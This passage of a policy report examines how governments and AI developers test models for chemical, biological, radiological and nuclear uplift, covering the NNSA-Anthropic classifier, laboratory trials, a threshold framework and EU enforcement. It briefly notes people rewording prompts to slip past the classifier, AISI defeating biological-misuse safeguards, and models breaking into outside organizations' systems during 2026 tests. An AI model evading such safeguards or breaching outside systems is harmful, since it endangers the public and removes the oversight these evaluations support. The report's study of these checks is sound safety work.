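### Objections to the arrangement

One objection is that the classifier may have nothing to protect. Experts at the 2025 workshop said that a terrorist's main obstacle is getting the nuclear material, and that a chatbot trained on public text may contain little information about weapon design that is both correct and secret. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has published evidence to the contrary. The classifier itself is not evidence, because it responds to what people ask about and would flag a conversation even if Claude could provide nothing useful.

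Anthropic's reply is mostly about the future. The company says that models are becoming more capable and that a private company cannot judge the nuclear risk alone. This seems reasonable but incomplete. Building a filter before a model becomes dangerous is easier than rushing to build one afterwards, and an attempt to get help may be worth noticing even if the help is poor. But much of the benefit would come from steps taken after a flag, such as closing the user's account or telling the authorities, and Anthropic's description does not cover whether it takes them.

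Someone might also object to a private company holding a government list of nuclear warning signs, because a thief could learn from it what to avoid saying. A stolen copy of the classifier might be nearly as useful, since the thief could try different wordings until one got through. Sharing the method with other companies adds more places from which the list or the classifier could leak.

However, NNSA chose what to put on the list and could leave out anything too sensitive to risk leaking. Anthropic had also been through more vetting than most technology companies. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's security agency granted it a top secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. The obvious alternatives also have problems. If NNSA ran the filter itself, a nuclear weapons agency would be reading the public's conversations with a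 chatbot, and if each company wrote its own list, it would be guessing at what the experts know. Letting the company hold a limited list looks like the least bad of these options, at least while the company keeps it secure.

The objection I find hardest to answer would be easy to state in a sentence: nobody outside can check the results.

The test prompts, the indicators and the traffic data belong to Anthropic or NNSA, and both have an interest in the project looking successful. NNSA confirmed the labels, so Anthropic did not evaluate its own work alone, but NNSA also helped build the tool.

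Publishing the test prompts would help people evade the classifier, so some secrecy is justified. But Anthropic could still publish the number of harmless test items, the share of traffic it monitors and the proportion of flags that turn out to be false, since these figures wouldn't help anyone build a weapon or avoid detection. Reviewers with security clearances who had no part in the project could examine the rest.

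### What developers disclose and who else uses the classifier

In public accounts of testing AI models for nuclear risks, developers tend to report either a conclusion or testers with access to classified information, but not both. OpenAI published a conclusion about its deep research model but had tested it without classified information. Anthropic worked with Energy Department experts who had access to such information, but published no conclusion from their red-teaming.

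Secrecy accounts for much of the difference. A company can describe what outside testers found when the subject is unclassified. For example, the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 names the research group METR as an outside tester and says METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's own assessment. NNSA could not let a company publish the agency's nuclear findings in the same detail, but it could let the company disclose that a test took place, on which model and when.

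Radiological risk gets even less attention. Anthropic says the classifier targets nuclear weapons development, and its account does not mention dirty bombs. Someone planning to spread radioactive material might ask about hospital equipment or transport, and those questions look much more like ordinary conversation. The published detection rate does not show how well the classifier would handle them.

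Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, hoping that other developers would build similar safeguards with NNSA. It is unclear whether any did. In 2026, the Forum described companies struggling with nuclear evaluations. Its account concerns tests more than filters, but it suggests that Anthropic's partnership had not solved the problem for other developers.

Besides a description of the method, a competitor would need the indicators, NNSA staff with time to check its labels, and a system for reviewing whatever its classifier flagged. NNSA's main budget for this work barely grew, so its experts probably could not repeat a year of red-teaming with several companies at once. The method cannot protect an open-weight model that people run on their own computers, because the developer never sees their conversations.

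### The dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the cooperation ran into a dispute unrelated to nuclear risk testing. The Department of War wanted to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced he was designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

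NNSA complied within days. Government documents cited by the US District Court for the Northern District of California show that it told its teams to "pause work" that it funded wherever they were using Anthropic's AI, and that it sent stop-work orders to the company. The court did not describe the work, but the instruction would seem to cover any NNSA-funded red-teaming of Claude then under way, since those tests require using the model.

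An NNSA spokesperson was less specific in public, telling Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that the Department of Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The statement did not mention the classifier.

Memorandum 25 was still in force and required testing that the president's new order made impossible for Anthropic, one of the leading developers. DOE could still test other companies' models, but NNSA had a publicly documented testing programme only with Anthropic.

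The classifier could keep running, since Anthropic operates it on its own systems. But the company stood to lose NNSA's help in keeping it up to date: new indicators, checks on new labels, and expert tests of each new model. A pause of a few weeks would do little harm to the classifier but could do more harm to testing. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction that restored the earlier arrangements. Twelve days later, Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it called its most capable frontier model to date. If NNSA had planned to test that model before the card came out, it lost several of the most useful weeks for testing.

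The injunction allowed NNSA to resume, but did not require it to. By July DOE was using Claude again, or had never entirely stopped. Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, was among three piloting it for writing code, according to FedScoop's *Energy IT shop not interested in Grok, Perplexity*. "Everybody wants it," said Dawn Zimmer, the department's chief information officer. This shows that the department had no lasting objection to the company, but it is weak evidence about tests for nuclear risks, which involve different people and classified computers.

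On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the administration had punished the company for its public criticism, and that orders by DOE and other agencies to stop using its products were unlawful. Agencies can still end their dealings with Anthropic for lawful reasons, so NNSA could decide that its experts would be more useful on other work.

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a separate procurement law, which the company challenged in a different court. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The decision keeps the company out of military contracts. NNSA is part of the Department of Energy, so the ruling does not obviously prevent the agency from testing Claude, though officials who work closely with the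 Pentagon may be cautious.

In early September the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, said that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together". But a day later a senior Pentagon official posted that the company was still a supply chain risk (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026). CAISI had renegotiated its testing partnerships by May, so the unclassified tests seem to have continued despite the dispute. It is unclear whether NNSA has red-teamed a Claude model since it sent the stop-work orders.

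## What capability tests and controlled experiments can measure

NNSA's experts tested Claude by questioning it. Agencies can also give a model a fixed list of questions, test a copy that no longer refuses to answer, or run an experiment in which some people have the model and others don't. Questioning a model mostly shows what it knows. Only an experiment with people comes close to measuring how much a model would help a would-be attacker, and a good one takes months.

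### Questions, altered models and expert testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models since late 2023 and relies a good deal on question sets. Its biology and chemistry sets each have more than 280 open-ended questions. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Models first beat the biologists in 2024, and by late 2025 the best scored 60% higher than the biologists, or about 61%.

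An agency can track progress cheaply by asking every new model the same questions. But once models outscore the experts, even higher scores show little about how dangerous the models are. Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale on many of the company's objectively scored tests.

Some newer tests set tasks instead of questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) requires models to combine biology with software over many steps, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini, also wrote and ran instructions that a robot used to assemble DNA in a real laboratory. If robots can do more of the bench work, a lack of practical skill will be less of a barrier to misuse than it used to be.

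Refusals make scores hard to interpret. When the biosecurity organization SecureBio tested models on a set of questions about laboratory methods, Claude Opus 4 refused more than half but did better on the rest than any other model in the comparison. Counting refusals as wrong answers can understate what a model knows, while leaving them out makes the score depend on which questions the model happened to answer.

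Testers can avoid the problem by using a copy of the model without its usual refusals, as Memorandum 25 asked DOE to do where appropriate. Anthropic runs its automated tests on several versions of a model, including one without these refusals, and reports the highest score. Ordinary users would get less help than that score suggests, and how much less depends on the safeguards. AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the expert time this took for biological misuse requests rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

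Experts can also follow up on an odd answer or notice that a plausible plan would fail. Experts who red-teamed Mythos Preview found that it was good at synthesizing published research but poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones, and that it tended to over-engineer. Expert opinion is hard to generalize, especially when it comes from only a few people, and Anthropic used just two experts for chemical weapons. Red-teaming also has no comparison group doing the same work without the model, so it can show that the model can give a dangerous answer but not how much the model would help a novice.

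### Uplift as a difference between groups

Researchers measure uplift by randomly assigning volunteers to do a task either with a model or with the internet alone. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model.

Suppose a share *p*₁ of the *n*₁ people with the model succeed, and a share *p*₀ of the *n*₀ people without it. The uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀. An approximate 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, is

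*p*₁ − *p*₀ ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*₀].

In a 2025 laboratory trial, one task was to keep cells alive and growing. Of the 77 people with AI models, 53 succeeded (68.8%), compared with 42 of the 76 who had only the internet (55.3%). The uplift was about 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −2 to +29. Because the interval includes zero, the result is not statistically significant by the usual convention, but this does not show that the uplift was zero. The models may have made no difference, or they may have helped more than a quarter of the group complete a task they would otherwise have failed.

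### The trial with 153 novices

The cell task comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest published trial of its kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

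The volunteers attempted five tasks that together imitate the making of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They got safety training and a stocked laboratory but no protocols, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team also registered its main measure in advance, which prevented it from choosing a flattering one later. (One of the two funders on the advisory board was the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body. Hong and colleagues report that funders had no authority over the design.)

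The trial's main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The trial found no clear difference, but too few people finished for it to detect a subtle one. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about two and a half.

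Hong and colleagues designed their trial expecting success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would probably have missed an effect that most biosecurity officials would want to know about.

The other results lean towards a small benefit. People with models did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps. Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, the advantage in the cell task was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). The team also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). But it chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate deserves less weight than the main measure.

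Hong and colleagues suggest that models that beat experts on written tests helped novices so little because novices may not know enough to recognize a wrong answer. On the DNA task, the models frequently gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because videos show the physical technique. Four in ten participants in the group with models never uploaded a picture of their work. More skilled users might have gained more, although participants in that group who used the models more heavily did no better.

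In a smaller trial from Los Alamos, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a basic genetic engineering exercise, five with a reasoning model and five without. The group with AI did better, but with five people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Writing a plan and carrying it out

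Models help people more when the task is purely written. AISI found that non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group using the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds ratios can make differences in success rates sound larger than they are. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this ratio would mean that about 54% of the model group did. If 5% had succeeded, it would mean about 20%. The difference is large in both cases, and the whole interval is well above 1, the value that would indicate no difference.

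*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices using AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as a group with only internet access on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The review suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work, which fits the results from Hong and colleagues.

AISI's own unpublished laboratory studies seem a little more worrying. AISI reports that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. These results do not measure uplift without the success rate of a group that had no model. More motivated novices may also have both consulted the model more and worked more carefully. Still, the results are a reason not to treat the trial of 153 novices as conclusive.

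### What an older null result implies for current models

Hong and colleagues tested models that are now more than a year old. Their result is good evidence that high scores on written tests do not translate directly into laboratory success, and written tests still have this shortcoming. It also gives anyone who repeats the trial a baseline. However, it does not establish an upper limit on what current models can do, and it did not rule out moderate uplift even in 2025.

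Developers' own judgements have changed since then. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". MCNAIR noted in an outside review of Anthropic's risk assessment that the company also treats several Claude models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic applies the safeguards without being sure that a model can give this help. For Mythos Preview, it wrote that confidence either way was hard to reach.

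Published human trials of 2026 models are mostly small or limited to written exercises. In one Anthropic trial, biology PhDs used Mythos Preview to construct catastrophic scenarios, and nobody produced a plan without critical shortcomings. In another, on a protocol for a difficult but published virus, performance was better than with earlier models. In November, the AI company Reflection reported a trial in which novices used either its new model, Beam, or the Chinese model Kimi K3 to plan the reconstruction of a virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices.

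That conclusion is too strong. Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, and a small sample cannot rule out much. The comparison was also between two models, so it can show whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3. That is useful for deciding whether to release Beam, but the results would also be similar if both models helped a great deal.

The choice of baseline affects how well an agency can track risk over time. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, so its figure includes most of what AI has added since then. If every developer compared its model only with the best rival model, five releases in a row could each raise a novice's odds of success by 20% and seem harmless, even though together they would multiply those odds by about two and a half.

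A large laboratory trial of 2026 models would settle more than any of these, but it fits badly with the way companies release models. One of the 2025 trial's senior authors makes this point in a post published by METR (2026). That trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, and its results appeared six months later. Memorandum 25 gave NNSA 30 days to evaluate a model, which is enough for questions and red-teaming but not for such a trial. A government can still commission a trial to learn about models in general, as AISI did for hacking in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which had 157 participants.

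Even a clear result would not be enough for officials to estimate risk, because most novices never try to make a virus, and those who do need more than laboratory skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift. They associated this result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

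### A rule for deciding when a model crosses a threshold

Developers promise extra precautions once a model gives "significant" or "material" help with CBRN weapons, but they seldom define those words precisely enough to test. A team from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights has proposed a definition. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, begin by fixing who takes part and what they plan. Participants need some relevant education but not a degree (none at all for the nuclear scenario), and the imagined attack has to aim at mass harm. Experts who do not know which plans had AI help then grade each stage for qualities such as accuracy and likelihood of success. The core decision rule works like this:

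1. Compare plans that people wrote from scratch with the model against plans that others wrote with ordinary internet search. The paper calls this difference generative uplift.
2. Compare plans that people revised with the model against their own earlier drafts. This is revisionist uplift.
3. Check that both differences are statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of comparisons.
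4. Check that both are at least 10% of the scale, for example 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100.
5. If any single measure passes all of these checks, the model provides material uplift.

The framework adds three conditions. Experts must rate at least 10% of the model's instruction as equal to that of an experienced teacher with a PhD. The model must give interactive technical instruction in more than 70% of cases. The experts' average estimates of success must exceed the rate at which real plots have succeeded. A model crosses the overall threshold only if it meets all of these conditions.

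Gupta and colleagues applied the framework to an unreleased model with 527 participants. Each plan received four to six expert ratings, and an extra expert was added when the others disagreed widely. The table gives the results, with the historical threshold for each estimate in brackets.

| Domain | Material uplift? | Instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
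|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

In response to the radiological result, Amazon added training data aimed at the weakness and updated its content filters. The model was below the thresholds when retested with the same framework. This is a rare public example of a measured uplift leading to a mitigation. The paper does not indicate that a government agency took part.

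The rule mainly guards against false alarms. For example, with 30 comparisons, the usual correction would require each to reach a significance level of about 0.0017 instead of 0.05. A difference must also be large enough to matter and appear twice. These precautions make sense if the worry is that a company will restrict a harmless model because of a fluke. For a weapon of mass harm, missing a real effect might be the worse mistake, and a strict rule with about 45 people in a group will miss some real effects. "No" in the table therefore means that the study did not confirm material uplift. Gupta and colleagues report averages and pass marks but no confidence intervals, so readers cannot tell how large an effect the study could have missed.

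The comparisons also have problems. Everyone who revised a plan had the model, so some of the improvement may have come from a second session of work. The success estimates in the table cover only plans made with AI, so plans made without it might also have passed the historical thresholds. The radiological delivery threshold comes from 3 attacks among 42 plots, and no radiological plot in the database caused 100 casualties. The written results describe the radiological uplift as generative but don't give the matching revisionist result that the rule requires.

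The biggest assumption is that an expert can tell from a document whether a plan would work. Gupta and colleagues accept this limit, since nobody can ethically test the plans. They also exclude people with real expertise, reasoning that experts could manage without a model. That makes sense for a company asking whether its product enables new attackers, but it leaves out the well-resourced teams that Anthropic worries about.

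### The public evidence on nuclear and radiological uplift

The Amazon study is the most substantial public evidence on nuclear and radiological uplift. An appendix to the paper calls it a randomized trial, but the methods describe staff trying to balance the groups by participants' earlier experience with AI and do not mention random assignment. If staff chose the groups, they may have differed in unmeasured ways. So there does not seem to be a clearly randomized published trial of nuclear or radiological uplift.

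The nuclear evidence is also narrower than it sounds, because participants planned how to acquire material and smuggle it across a border but did not design a weapon. That is a reasonable way to study terrorists, whose main obstacle is getting the material, but it does not test whether a model could help a government's weapon designers.

Other sources add little about nuclear and radiological risks. An earlier Anthropic trial, listed by Gupta and colleagues, involved 30 experts and a mixture of CBRN subjects, and found no significant uplift from Claude 3. OpenAI's tests of deep research used only unclassified questions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 spends less than a page on radiological and nuclear risks, compared with about ten pages on biological results. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists biology and chemistry among the areas AISI covered,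 but not nuclear or radiological risk. By late November 2026, AISI had published two more posts on chemistry and biology, but none with a title about nuclear or radiological risk.

Secrecy explains part of this, since only people cleared for nuclear secrets can grade a test of weapon design. Even on less sensitive subjects, AISI wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then mainly shared results within government and with companies. Radiological sources are less secret than warheads, but a realistic test would still cover weak points in how hospitals and industry protect them.

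It is also hard to find a safe substitute for the task of building a nuclear weapon. Biologists can ask a novice to make a harmless virus, which takes much of the same skill as making a dangerous one, but there is no harmless version of a nuclear explosive that a student could assemble in eight weeks. Researchers could test separate skills, such as calculation or handling sealed equipment, but they would have to guess how much each contributes to building a weapon.

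The difficulty of obtaining materials makes a change in success rates even harder to detect, because an experiment needs many more people if almost nobody can succeed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40%, researchers need about 80 people per group. For a rise from 1% to 2%, which is also a doubling, they need about 2,300 per group.

This thin record may mean that the risk is small. Terrorists who cannot get plutonium or enriched uranium gain little from better advice, developers may see no point in long tests of a remote danger, and the one large study found no nuclear uplift. But outsiders may also be unable to judge the risk, because the people able to run the decisive tests work for NNSA and publish nothing about the results.

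AI probably adds little to the risk of terrorists building a nuclear explosive, mostly because that risk depends on how well nuclear material is physically secured and hardly at all on what a model knows. The case for reassurance is much weaker for radiological weapons, because the material is easier to get and the only large public study found uplift there and in no other area. No public experiment has tested whether a model would help governments that already have nuclear material, and it is difficult to see how one could.

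## How other governments divide the work

NNSA employs scientists who can judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons, but neither it nor CAISI can make a company hand over a model. European Union officials have been able to demand access to a company's model, including its weights, since August 2026, but they have no weapon scientists of their own. Britain, much like the United States, depends on companies' cooperation. China's public guidance mostly concerns what developers should keep out of their training data.

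### The United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is CAISI's British counterpart. The UK government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, saying the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In a letter about the change, a UK government minister described instructing AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". AISI can download open-weight models and test them, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test closed ones.

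That cooperation grew out of voluntary commitments that companies made at international summits in Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. After the King's Speech of 2024, the UK government promised to place "binding requirements" on the handful of companies developing the most powerful systems and to strengthen AISI's role. AISI did its 2024 and 2025 tests without such a law. In that period, safeguards against biological misuse became much harder for its experts to defeat. Developers were evidently fixing the kind of weaknesses AISI looks for, though not necessarily because AISI had found them.

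AISI can also draw on secret knowledge held elsewhere in government. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament names as partners the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and "the national security community", including the National Cyber Security Centre. The defence laboratory probably matters most for CBRN risks, because it runs Porton Down, where British scientists study how to defend against chemical and biological weapons. These scientists know which steps real attackers tend to fail at, and can steer AISI towards questions it would not find in published papers.

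The government's examples of what AISI covers do not include nuclear or radiological weapons, but this does not mean that AISI excludes them. The people who could grade a test of warhead design work at AWE, the Ministry of Defence body that builds Britain's warheads. The Office for Nuclear Regulation oversees security at civil nuclear sites. Both could fall under "the national security community". British officials have the same reasons as American ones to keep tests of weapon design away from a civilian institute that publishes reports, so a split like the one between CAISI and NNSA would make sense. The public statements do not make clear whether Britain has one.

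The joint tests with the American institute, which began in late 2024 and included biological capabilities, fit this pattern. Joint testing makes good use of the short time a developer allows before a release, but the result counts as one test rather than two independent ones. Nuclear risk was outside the American institute's remit, so if the two countries wanted to compare findings on what warhead information models contain, they would more likely have used NNSA's existing channels for classified information.

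AISI says it "cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives" because the work is sensitive. It publishes trends and selected results on biology and chemistry, which is more than NNSA has published on nuclear risk.

### What EU law requires of developers

The EU puts the main burden on companies. Its 2024 AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. Developers of the most advanced models, legally termed models "with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. As originally passed, the Act presumed that a model belonged to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act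 rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents first among these harms.

The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted, provides it. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety chapter. Signing the code is voluntary and does not prove compliance with the Act. The Act's duties are mandatory, so a company that refuses to sign has to show some other way of meeting them.

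CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers following the code must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, offensive cyber capability and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore can't leave out radiological weapons because nobody at the company has thought about them. From the first notification to the years after release, the work goes roughly like this:

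1. The developer notifies the Commission that it is developing such a model.
2. It writes a safety framework, which sets out tiers of risk and the safeguards that each tier would require. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.
3. It runs lighter tests at chosen points during development.
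4. Before release it does a full assessment. For each risk it writes scenarios, gathers outside information such as records of past incidents, tests the model, and estimates the risk.
5. It decides whether the risk is acceptable under its own criteria. If not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.
6. It reports to the AI Office on what it did.
7. It monitors the model after release, and reviews the framework at least once every 12 months, or sooner if something goes wrong.

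The fourth step could become a formality if a company tested a version of the model that refuses everything. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code prevents this by requiring testers to match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, for instance by giving it tools or fine-tuning it. If a plausible terrorist group could fine-tune an open-weight model, the developer should test a fine-tuned copy. Memorandum 25 contained a similar provision for DOE.

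Signatories must protect a model from theft as well as misuse, and specify which kinds of attacker their security is meant to stop, as the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Treatment* (2025) notes. This matters for CBRN risks because someone who steals the weights can remove the model's refusals and run it without the developer's filters.

The fifth step is the weak one, because the company writes the criteria for acceptable risk and then judges its own model against them. The code also sensibly lets the depth of the work vary with the size of the risk, but this means a developer who believes that nuclear risk is remote can cover it in a page, as Anthropic did in one system card. Whether the system is more than self-assessment depends on how well the AI Office can check companies' answers.

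### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office, part of the EU's executive, the European Commission, gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model, require safeguards, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For the largest developers, the fine could be hundreds of millions of euros.

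*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office test a model if the developer's information is not enough to judge whether it has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk across the EU, especially after an alert from the Office's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Office must first consult a board of member states. It therefore tests when it has a particular reason to, whereas Biden's White House wanted DOE to test models routinely.

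Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the AI Office's access to a model it decides to test may include source code, weights, the computers that host the model and everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the testers ask. This is especially useful for CBRN work, where the questions themselves can be sensitive. CAISI gets versions of models with reduced safeguards too, but only from companies that choose to provide them.

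The Commission can block a model before opening formal proceedings if the risk is serious and urgent and the developer appears, on first examination, to have broken the law. NNSA and CAISI have no equivalent power under their testing arrangements.

These powers are weakest against open-weight models. Officials can order a company to stop offering one in Europe, but they can't retrieve the copies that people have already downloaded. Nearly all the benefit therefore has to come from assessing these models before release.

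It is also unclear how far the powers reach before a model's release. The Commission says the duties apply from the start of a large training run until the model's retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a Brussels researcher interviewed in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), points out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product reaches the market. A company might keep its most dangerous model for internal use and argue that it was never on the market, even though a thief or a malicious employee could still get access to it.

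### How the AI Office has used them

In the year before August 2026, the AI Office held what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The European Commission describes these as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. It said that one important thing would not change in August.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which draws on the experience of a firm that represents developers in Europe. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. More than 30 companies received requests, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Soares reports that the requests focused on protection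 from security threats, access for independent outside testers, and monitoring after release. None of these subjects is specific to CBRN weapons, but the answers on outside testing could reveal who, if anyone, had checked a model's knowledge of biology.

The AI Office then turned to hacking. During tests in 2026, models from several developers had broken into the systems of outside organizations. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Officials also acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a required report about an incident in May. If a company can fail to report an incident that outsiders noticed, the AI Office can't safely assume it will hear about a worrying biology test conducted entirely in-house.

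The Commission does not seem to have announced its own CBRN evaluation, or a fine or recall under the new powers. Four months is a short time for any of these, so their absence is weak evidence about how willing it is to act.

Staffing may limit the EU's AI Office more than the law does. A Commission vice-president told a member of the European Parliament that the office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", which prepares them better for assessing hacking cases than for judging a virology protocol. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office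 Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Outside expertise on CBRN risks

The AI Office has bought some of the missing knowledge. It put out a tender for technical help worth €9.08 million, with CBRN risk as the first of six lots, as The EU AI Act Newsletter reported. The first lot went to a consortium under FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. *FAR.AI's* announcement of the award, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), describes three years of work:

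- workshops with the AI Office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds;
- evaluation tools and a standard way to report results;
- red-teaming of models, including how much they might help someone who wants a CBRN weapon;
- regular briefings for the Commission on new models, incidents and safeguards.

The thresholds could be the most valuable item. The code leaves each company to define acceptable risk, and official thresholds would give the AI Office a benchmark for judging those definitions.

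The sum is small for this much work. An even split of the €9.08 million would give the CBRN lot about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year, though the actual split may be quite different. That would pay for a few specialists and some question sets, but it would cover little of the cost of a laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices, let alone a new trial for each generation of models.

The same few organizations also work for different governments and for developers. SecureBio is building the consortium's biological tests and had already won a contract for such tests from CAISI (SecureBio, 2026). Using one supplier should make American and European results easier to compare, but both governments may miss any danger that SecureBio overlooks. Another member, Nemesys Insights, worked with Amazon on its framework for measuring uplift. When the Commission appoints independent experts to evaluate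 a model, it has to consider any contracts they had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. It does not have to reject experts who had such contracts, and in a field this small it might struggle to find any who had never worked for a developer.

### Where national control of nuclear secrets gets in the way

No contractor of this kind can do for the AI Office what NNSA's scientists can do for the US government. France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons, and the French state controls its weapon secrets. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state and let a member withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. So although the Commission can order an American company to provide access to its model, it can't order French weapon scientists to assess the model's answers.

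France could volunteer an expert to mark answers, but marking one as correct would confirm a secret to the AI Office, which works for 27 countries and hires outside contractors. The regulation on evaluations has detailed provisions for "business secrets and other confidential information", the kind of secret a market regulator usually handles. A warhead design needs stricter handling, and only a few people in the AI Office could be allowed to see one.

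US secrecy law could also conflict with a developer's duties to the AI Office. Suppose NNSA tested a model and found that it could produce Restricted Data. The developer would owe the AI Office an assessment of the model's CBRN risk, but US law could forbid it to include the most important finding. The code by Samwald and colleagues preserves duties of confidentiality only "to the extent required by Union law", which does not obviously cover an American secret. The developer would probably report that a government had tested the model but leave out the result. The AI Office would then have to decide whether the risk was acceptable without knowing what the test had found.

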